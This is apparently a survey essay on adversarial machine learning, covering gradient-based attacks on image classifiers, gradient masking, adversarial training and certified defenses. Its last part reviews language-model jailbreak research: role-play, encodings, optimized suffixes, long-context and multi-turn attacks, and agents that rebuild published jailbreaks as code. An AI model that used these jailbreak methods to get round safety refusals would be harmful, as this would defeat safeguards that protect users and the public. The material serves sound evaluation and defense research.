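Most of these attacks find the altered image in much the same way that developers train a network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini said in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

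The most common version, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel, which shows whether making that pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
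5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times.

In symbols, each round computes

new x = clip(x + α × sign(slope of L at x)),

where "clip" stands for step 4. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel of brightness 100 can reach 108 in four rounds and stays there unless its slope changes sign. The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test the linear account is a single round with α equal to ε. More rounds help because the slope changes along the way, and the search measures it again at each new point.

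### Gradient masking

The search fails if the slope doesn't reliably show how to change the image. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist, but this search can't find them. This is called gradient masking because the defense hides the slope, or gradient.

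In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients that result from how a defense is built.

| Form | What is wrong with the slope | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | It is zero, missing or wrong, for example because the defense rounds its input | Run the defense as it is, but compute the slope from a smooth stand-in |
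| Random | It differs each time because the defense makes random changes | Average the slope over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | It becomes extremely small or large over a long chain of computations | Use a stand-in for the chain, or search over other variables |

Thermometer encoding, an example of the first form, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues computed the slope as if the encoding changed smoothly with the pixel value, and accuracy fell to 30 percent, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

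Another defense resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers considered an attack on the full range of random choices computationally impossible, but an attacker can average the slope over a sample of choices to find a direction that works for most of the possible choices. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

The third form arises when a defense processes the image many times in a row. The slope through the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps. Fifty steps that each multiply the slope by 0.5 shrink it to less than a millionth of a billionth of its size, while fifty that each multiply it by 1.5 make it more than 600 million times larger. PixelDefend has such a chain. It "purifies" an image by moving it toward images that are likely under a model of natural images. Since purifying changes an image only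 slightly, an attacker can compute the slope as if the image were unchanged. This attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46 percent to 9 percent.

Four warning signs can reveal masking of any form:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes fails to bring accuracy to zero.
- Random changes find errors that the search misses.

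The first, second and fourth signs are suspicious because the attacker with more options does worse. The third is suspicious because an attacker with no limit can turn every image into the same gray square, which no classifier can label correctly. Athalye and colleagues found at least one of the signs in every masking defense they knew of. Thermometer encoding, for instance, scored 80 percent against its designers' white-box attack but only 67 percent against adversarial examples made on a different network.

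Researchers still use these signs to detect faulty attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, reports that one network kept 16 percent accuracy under an attack allowed to change every pixel completely. The researchers took this and similar results as evidence of masking. They then began refining a different attack that had usually done better in earlier experiments.

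### Three surveys

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Six did much worse than reported against a strong attack, even though the attacker did not know there was a detector. All ten failed when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Five had added no robustness and three only a little.

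The strongest detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. The first attack designed against it failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98 percent of these attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attacks needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, though still too small to see. They call this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break. Carlini and Wagner measured how large a change an attacker needs, rather than accuracy when the size of the change is capped, so "broken" has a less strict meaning here than in the later surveys.

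The 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues had the clearest selection rule. It covered all nine papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine described a detector that its designers had not offered as a defense. Seven of the methods relied on gradient masking. Attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 9 percent or less when the methods were tested without adversarial training. Attacks partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, reducing its accuracy to 55 percent. The other two methods used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

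In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, each of which illustrated a different idea. They reported every defense they had selected, whatever the outcome. According to Carlini, only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack. The defenders acknowledged that the new attacks worked in every case but one, in which they did not reply.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer kept only its largest activations and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image altered which ones it kept and made the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points near the image. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50 percent to 0.16 percent, again far below what adversarial training achieves by itself. Another defense masked gradients by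 accident, because one step took the exponential of a number and then its logarithm, which mathematically changes nothing but made the computed slopes unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defense.

Masking does not account for all thirteen failures. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change. It caught standard attacks because some produce images that barely cross into the wrong class, and others produce images that the network classifies with abnormal confidence. These attacks searched effectively but for the wrong kind of image, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. With a further adjustment for the noise, their attack reduced the detection rate from a claimed 71.4 percent to zero.

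### The minus sign

SABRE, a defense accepted at a top computer security conference in 2024, filters an image before a network classifies it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of its code on CIFAR-10, each time by editing one line. The original code computed the slope from a crude stand-in for the filter, although the filter's own slope was usable. Removing the stand-in brought accuracy to zero. The second version rounded the pixels and supplied a smoothed slope that pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The third rounded the pixels without smoothing the slope, so the slope was zero.

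The fourth version no longer used rounding, but the designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reasoned that if following the slope made the classifier more accurate, going the opposite way should make it less accurate. He put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, and accuracy dropped to 4 percent.

Carlini added the extra character to the attack, not the defense. In the talk where he demonstrated the trick, the defense's accuracy was 92 percent on unaltered images and 5 percent under the modified attack. People often retell this as a one-character change that cut the defense from 92 percent to 5 percent, which leaves out that the first figure was measured without an attack. Carlini did not establish why the slope pointed the wrong way. The result proves that the defense failed and that its evaluation was faulty, but it doesn't explain why either happened.

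The published paper already contained warning signs. It reported about 93 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture gray. SABRE's designers replied that this objection was sound in theory but did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. But an attacker can turn a picture gray without searching. The designers also explained that by an adaptive attack they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, a definition under which a static evaluation counts as adaptive. They had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work.

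### What the diagnosis explains

Gradient masking does well on all four tests of an explanation. It explains the failure of defenses with little else in common, such as rounding, random resizing and purification. It also predicts when the failure will not occur. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found no masking in two defenses, and those were the only two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce.

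Removing the supposed cause of a defense's apparent robustness also changes how well attacks work. The defense that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2024 used an unusual rule to combine predictions from several layers of a network. The attackers replaced the rule with a plain average, found adversarial examples for this simpler version and tried them on the real defense. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33 percent, compared with 54 percent when they ran the same kind of search directly on the defense. If the rule had made the network robust, rather than hiding the slope that the search follows, these images should have done no better than those from the direct search.

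The diagnosis also gave reason to expect problems in this new case. To test the defenders' attack, Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 percent of the time, so it was too weak to support the defenders' claim. The stronger attack then needed only known techniques.

Masking explains why defenders measured higher accuracy in their evaluations than a better attack would have found. It doesn't explain why the underlying classifiers fail, and removing the masking doesn't make it easier to choose between linearity, non-robust features and superposition as explanations.

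Some of the breaks did produce evidence about why classifiers fail, and most of it counted against popular explanations. Thermometer encoding was meant to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for these failures. Once attacks got around the gradient masking, a network with the encoding but no adversarial training was as easy to fool as an ordinary one. This is evidence against the linear explanation only to the extent that the encoding made the network less linear over the range of changes an attacker makes to an input.

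PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were based on another idea, that adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural-looking images. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched only among images the generator can produce and still found adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defense would have left these unchanged, but the real one altered them because its search for the closest image was imperfect. This is partly why Defense-GAN kept 55 percent accuracy under attack.

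One detector relied on another supposed property of adversarial examples, a statistical difference between natural and altered digits in MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders, which are almost always black in the originals and slightly brighter after an attack. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. The finding corrects a mistaken belief about adversarial examples, which breaking the defense alone would not do, but it does not explain what causes them.

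### Why the error came back

Researchers kept making this error after it had been named. Two years after the 2018 survey, Carlini found defenses failing in the same way and saw no new deep lesson in how they broke. He was most worried that the defenders knew about masking and argued at length that their results had another cause. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reviewed nine defenses that adapt while in use and found the reported accuracy too high in every paper. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

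Carlini gives three reasons why ineffective defenses get published. Good evaluations are hard, especially for people without a background in security. There are too few qualified reviewers for so many papers, so some weak papers are accepted by luck. And a team that has spent six months on a defense has little reason to attack it seriously, because breaking it would leave them with a negative result that no conference wants.

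Masking can also arise without carelessness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares it to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to test. A team that keeps adjusting a defense until a certain attack fails will end up with either a robust classifier or one that defeats only that attack. The second is much easier to build, and the team can't tell it from the first until someone tries another attack.

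Researchers tried to turn the diagnosis into tools. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposed six automatic checks that detect when an attack has gone wrong, with a fix for each. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and includes one attack that doesn't use slopes. The paper recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, but defenders have since wrongly treated it as sufficient. The 62 percent score that Zhang and colleagues cut to 11 percent came from AutoAttack, and SABRE's designers had also run it.

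Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. For images, a person usually had to study the defense and write a program to break it, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a survey of language-model defenses. That conclusion no longer holds in general. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents a paper and its code and asked them to produce working attacks. The best agent broke 21 percent of the published defenses in the first tests. In a later version of the paper, several agents using models from 2025 together broke 37 percent of the published defenses and 87 percent of a set that had been rewritten as exercises. If such agents become cheap enough to run on every submission, defenders will no longer be able to skip a proper evaluation on the grounds that it takes too long.

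### Which defenses the breakers chose

The people who broke the defenses in the surveys also chose them, so the impression that nearly every defense fails may not hold for the whole literature. According to the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers had shown more than 30 published defenses to be ineffective, which is a small part of that literature. To build the paper's test set, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched for papers on defenses and found 1,652 candidates, some of them false matches. Only 211 were clearly defenses, came with code and differed enough from one another, and the team could get just 46 of those to run.

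Publishing habits add to the bias. Academics rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to group several defenses that share a new kind of failure. This can make a shared weakness such as masking look more widespread than it is. The 2018 survey largely avoids this problem because it took every eligible paper from one conference, but there were only nine. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose defenses by outcome, but they deliberately picked one per idea, so their breaking all thirteen is not an estimate of how many defenses fail in general.

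Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a broader sample of 49 models, taken from recent papers and without random components. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, but the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for only 13 models, and 30 points for eight of those. Most of the others lost a few points. These drops are minimums, because a fixed set of attacks misses failures that an adaptive attack would find. The sample did better largely because it included many variants of adversarial training.

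Even this sample left out defenses from several teams that did not answer Croce and Hein's request or could not provide a model or code. These omissions could matter, because nobody knows how those defenses would have done. When no one else can run a defense, the only evidence that it works comes from its designers' own attacks.

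## The two image defenses that held up: adversarial training and certification

Two kinds of defense for image classifiers, adversarial training and certified defenses, have withstood the attacks that broke most of the others. Both methods that survived the 2018 survey used adversarial training. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer. Both kinds offer robustness only to changes within a budget.

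### Robustness within a budget

A model is robust on an image x, for a budget ε, if it gives the correct answer on every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images on which this holds. The definition doesn't cover changes outside the budget, even ones that would fool no person, such as a slight rotation or a shift in color. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

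Even two budgets for the same pixels can allow different changes. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, the total change, again the square root of the summed squares, can reach about 1.74. A budget that caps the total at 0.5 forbids a change that large, but it allows the attacker to change a single value by half the brightness range, which the first budget forbids. Robustness under either budget therefore implies only partial robustness under the other.

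Some of the benefit of adversarial training extends beyond the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues compared dozens of robust models and found that those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on photographs from other sources. But networks trained against the 8/255 budget were worse than ordinary ones at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes.

### Training against the worst case

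Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

minimum over weights θ of the average over images of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ ].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum in front is the defender's: to find weights for which even the worst change does little harm. On CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

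1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255, then run seven rounds of projected gradient descent against the current weights, with a step of 2/255.
3. Keep the correct labels, so that an altered dog is still labeled "dog".
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images.
5. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

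Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope computed with the worst-case image held fixed. Neural networks are not smooth, and the search in step 2 finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In the experiments, the loss under attack still fell steadily.

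Recomputing the attacks matters because an altered image is the worst case only for the weights it was made against. It is also only one point in the permitted region, which has 2³⁰⁷² corners for a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on a fixed set of altered images can learn to classify those correctly and still misclassify others in the region.

Mądry and colleagues observed a version of this problem even with fresh attacks. When they trained a network with the one-step attack at a large budget, the attack produced such a narrow range of changes that the network overfitted to them and had no robustness against the many-step search. Training with the one-step attack worked reasonably well at smaller budgets, because the attack then finds nearly the same images as the many-step search.

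Attacks designed for other networks also understated how vulnerable the defended network was. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly, but only 50.0 percent after a seven-step attack computed from its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2 percent on images altered to fool a separately trained copy, and 86.0 percent on images altered to fool an ordinary network of the same design. A defender who tested only with images from the ordinary network would have thought the problem nearly solved.

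Training against a search helps only if the search comes close to the true worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two data sets and started the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended in many different places, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using slopes would do much better. This is good evidence but not a proof, since a rare and much worse point could still exist.

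A twenty-step attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.8 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for a one-step attack. Gradient masking often produces the opposite pattern, with the longer attack doing less damage. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2 percent for the same network with ordinary training. Smaller networks sometimes learned nothing from adversarial training and gave every image the same label. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's perturbation budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

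### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such a proof by changing the classifier. Their method starts with any classifier f and makes many copies of an image x, adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often for these noisy copies.

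Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose total size is below

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

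The proof considers what an attacker can do to the cloud of noisy copies. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap, so f must still give the original class on many of the copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most from the move. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for it the probability of the original class falls to

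Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − size of δ / σ ).

In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the original class with a probability of at least 75 percent. At 0.64 the guaranteed probability drops to 50 percent, so the proof doesn't cover larger changes. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because some f with the same probabilities would fail just beyond the proven radius.

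The proof covers only the smoothed classifier, not f itself. It guarantees that changes within the radius won't alter the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The radius limits the total change to the image, so a radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image allows just under three brightness steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values. Covering every attack within the common budget of 8/255 per value would take a radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.5, f would then have to give the same class on more than 99.97 percent of noisy copies.

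In practice the guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a chance of up to 0.1 percent that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Everyday predictions can use far fewer copies, and the classifier abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can therefore make it abstain by pushing the vote toward a tie, without causing a wrong prediction.

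The certified accuracies were modest. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49 percent of images, and it classified 67 percent of clean images correctly. At radius 3.0, the best classifier was correct and certified on 12 percent of images and classified 44 percent of clean images correctly. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the image.

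### A common test

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, so comparing its variants requires a test that a weak defense is unlikely to pass. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth tries random changes.

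RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, fixes the data sets and budgets. It also excludes models on which a standard attack is unreliable because they have zero slope, make random choices or run their own search for every image. These rules exclude many masked defenses, but also randomized smoothing. AutoAttack raises a warning if its random search finds noticeably more errors than the attacks that use slopes. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners Take All, the defense that masked gradients on purpose. AutoAttack cut the defense's accuracy from a reported 52.4 percent to 18.5 percent, and rerunning the random search from 30 starting points cut it to 7.4 percent.

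Another such case appears in an early 2024 copy of the leaderboard, included in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Carlini's website. One flagged model scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. Images altered to attack the network it was built from lowered its score to 64.20 percent, and the leaderboard ranks it by the lower number.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. In the same copy, one model has 32.64 percent under AutoAttack and 32.24 percent by proof, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But that model classifies only 44.73 percent of clean images correctly.

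*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This is a fair warning against reading the scores as real-world risk, but it is weaker evidence that detectors are a solution, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade them and detectors have done badly against attacks that are. The test remains in general use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

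### The record, and whether it has stopped

The table gives the best model from each year on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures up to 2023 come from the copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. The last figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the leaderboard as it stood in July 2026.

| Year of the model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
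| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 43.1 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 30.2 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 25.7 |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | 25.8 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 22.2 |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 18.3 |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' method. Its accuracy under attack, 44.04 percent, is less than two points below the 45.8 percent they reported, whereas many other defenses of the period lost nearly all of their reported accuracy.

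The gap in the last column doesn't show the full loss in accuracy, because a robust model also does worse on clean images than an ordinary one. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5 percent. Bunzel compared 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, and the robust ones scored 7.9 points lower on average. The losses are larger on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the most robust model reaches 75.13 percent on clean images and 44.78 percent under attack.

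In his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that progress on this problem had plateaued. In 2020, extending the trend in a straight line would have suggested about 90 percent by 2024. The table supports him for 2020 to 2022, when the record rose by only 0.7 points. It rose by almost nine points over the next two years, less than half the pace of 2018 to 2020. "Plateau" was therefore too strong a word for the whole period, though Carlini was right that the field had fallen far short of the earlier trend.

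The record has not changed since 2024, and Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard from after that year. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, presented in 2025) came close with 74.97 percent. The leaderboard may be unchanged partly because fewer researchers submit to it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still reports gains from adding the internal features of an image generator to adversarial training.

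### What more scale can buy

Much of the recent progress came from generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the network that set the 2023 record also trained on 50 million generated ones. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on original images alone kept 56.9 percent accuracy under a 40-round attack, while one trained on a mix with 90 percent generated images kept 73.8 percent. Longer training and a larger network also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31 to 74.97 percent.

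Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality and fitted the results to a formula. For perfect synthetic images it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More weights and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The formula helped them choose more efficient settings, with which they set a record of 73.71 percent. The later record of 75.28 percent belongs to a network of the same design with an added filter that blocks small variations in its features, the method of *MeanSparse* (2024).

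The study forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent as networks grew. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end chips. That is at least a hundred million times what the study's own best model needed. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the data, so it is only a rough guide, and it applies to the training methods of 2024.

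Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best model got wrong to find out why the ceiling exists. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. By their criteria, 727 of the images no longer showed the labeled class clearly, and some plainly showed a different one. Average human accuracy was 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming people would get all the other test images right. Three raters from the team are a small sample, but the finding exposes a flaw in how the problem is defined, because changes within the budget of 8/255 are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged and sometimes do not. Without the invalid images, the same model scores 79.49 percent.

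### Did these defenses need an explanation?

Neither defense started from an explanation of why networks have adversarial examples. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier. Mądry and colleagues needed a perturbation budget, a search that came close to the worst case within it, and a network large enough to learn from the results. Relying less on an explanation also helped them. Training against the one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear, failed at large budgets, while their many-step search works whether or not the linear explanation is right.

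Both methods needed a precisely defined problem, because without a limit on how much an attacker can change an image, there is no worst case to train against and no radius to prove. Adversarial training also needed a strong test to distinguish it from defenses that only hid the gradient, while certification could rely on its proof.

Explanations of why models fail gained more from these defenses than they contributed to them. Ilyas and colleagues, like Gorton and Lewis, relied on adversarially trained networks for some of their main experiments. The idea of non-robust features also suggests why robust models are less accurate on unaltered images, since a network that doesn't use fragile patterns loses real evidence about the label.

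The lack of an explanation may still hinder research. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms, better network designs and attacks that keep the image true to its label. Their formula predicts how slowly errors will fall as networks and data sets grow, but it doesn't explain why they fall slowly, so it offers little guidance on what a better algorithm should do differently.

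## What hundreds of jailbreak papers record

Nothing limits how a jailbreak may be worded, so attackers can keep finding new ones. Researchers have no natural unit for counting them, and any total depends on when two jailbreaks count as the same attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one curated set of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and collections of more than 200 attacks. For a survey, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 271 candidate studies and identified 116 distinct attacks after removing duplicates and work outside their scope.

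### Kinds of jailbreak

Most published jailbreaks belong to at least one of six kinds:

- **Role-play.** The prompt sets the request in a story or gives the model a character to play.
- **Encodings.** The attacker disguises the request, for example as a cipher, a rare language or a piece of computer code.
- **Optimized suffixes.** A search program finds text, often meaningless to people, that makes a refusal less likely when it follows the request.
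- **Long contexts.** A large amount of other text comes before the request, such as many examples of an assistant complying.
- **Multi-turn conversation.** The attacker works up to the request over several messages.
- **Model-written attacks.** Another language model writes the prompts and often revises them in light of the target's replies.

These kinds overlap, because a language model can write a role-play prompt and a search program can improve one. Fang and colleagues therefore classify each attack twice, by how the attacker finds the prompt and by how the prompt packages the request. Their four search methods and five kinds of packaging allow 20 combinations. The 30 attacks they studied fall into only 12 of these combinations, and two of the combinations contain 12 attacks. Seven of those 12 attacks disguise the request in a single prompt written without search, and the other five refine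 a story or role using the target's replies.

Two surveys from 2026 divide the attacks differently. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues sort 34 attacks into seven classes by their main mechanism. Mia and colleagues first separate attacks that need access to the model's internals (white-box) from those that don't (black-box). They then sort black-box attacks by the part of an AI agent they target, such as its memory or its tools, and white-box attacks by their search method.

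| Attack | Kind | Class in Xu and colleagues | Class in Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Model-written | Uses another language model | Black-box, through the user's messages |
| ArtPrompt | Encoding | Exploits a flaw in the model | Black-box, through the user's messages |
| CodeAttack | Encoding | Human-designed strategy | Black-box, through the user's messages |
| GCG | Optimized suffix | Uses the model's internal signals | White-box, follows slopes |
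| AutoDAN | Optimized prompt | Uses the model's internal signals | White-box, tries many candidates |

One survey puts PAIR, ArtPrompt and CodeAttack in three different classes, and the other puts them all in one. GCG and AutoDAN share a class only in the survey by Xu and colleagues. The surveys serve different purposes. Someone securing an agent needs to know where an attack enters, while someone comparing methods needs to know how the attacker finds the prompt. Even the facts recorded about an attack can depend on the scheme. Xu and colleagues list DeepInception, which uses layered fictional scenarios, as a multi-round attack, but Fang and colleagues list it as a single prompt.

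### Turning papers into working code

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to keep tests of language models up to date with new attacks. It uses AI agents to turn a paper into a program:

1. One agent reads the paper, and the original code if there is any, and writes a detailed plan.
2. Another agent writes the program.
3. A third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back corrections.
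4. The system runs the program on the model and requests used in the paper, where possible with the same judge.
5. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent gets one chance to repair the program.

The system rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers, taking an average of 28 minutes per attack. For eight of the attacks, it had only the text of the paper. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but this figure understates the differences because results above and below the published rates cancel out. The average gap, regardless of direction, was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. Eighteen of the 30 were within five points.

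The repair step also tends to raise the average, since it applies only to attacks that fall short. Six attacks went through it, and Fang and colleagues' figures imply that the overall average would otherwise have been one to two points below the published rates. The results are still good evidence that most of these papers describe attacks that work roughly as reported, but they don't show that the published rates are valid, because faithfully reproducing an experiment that used a lenient judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes.

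The gaps also show that success rates depend on details that have little to do with the idea behind an attack. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared programs built from the paper alone with programs built from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5 percent without the code and 86.3 percent with it, and for one attack the difference was 48.6 points. The code mostly added small choices, such as default settings, exact prompt formats and when to retry. The attack that beat its published rate by 20 points did so largely because the new program retried more reliably.

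Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. On GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the attacks succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from zero to 94 percent. An attack's class did little to predict its success. Two variants of one attack that disguises requests succeeded 94 and 90 percent of the time on GPT-5.1, while another attack in the same class never succeeded. Requests packaged as code or other formal structures succeeded 65.2 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1 percent of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company.

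The classes therefore describe how attackers make prompts and what the prompts look like, but they explain failures poorly because they don't predict which models will fail. The common test is also limited because it ran each attack with the settings from its paper, which gave some attacks more tries than others.

### What a success rate measures

Of 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such rates can be compared only if they represent quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

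The Llama 2 comparison that set 392 answers against one breaches the first condition. Despite its name, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one try succeeds. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose p is 10 percent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent.

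The result also depends on how the chances are spread over the requests. A second model might always answer one harmful request in ten and never answer the others. Its average success rate for a single try is also 10 percent, but ten tries don't raise it, because the other requests never succeed.

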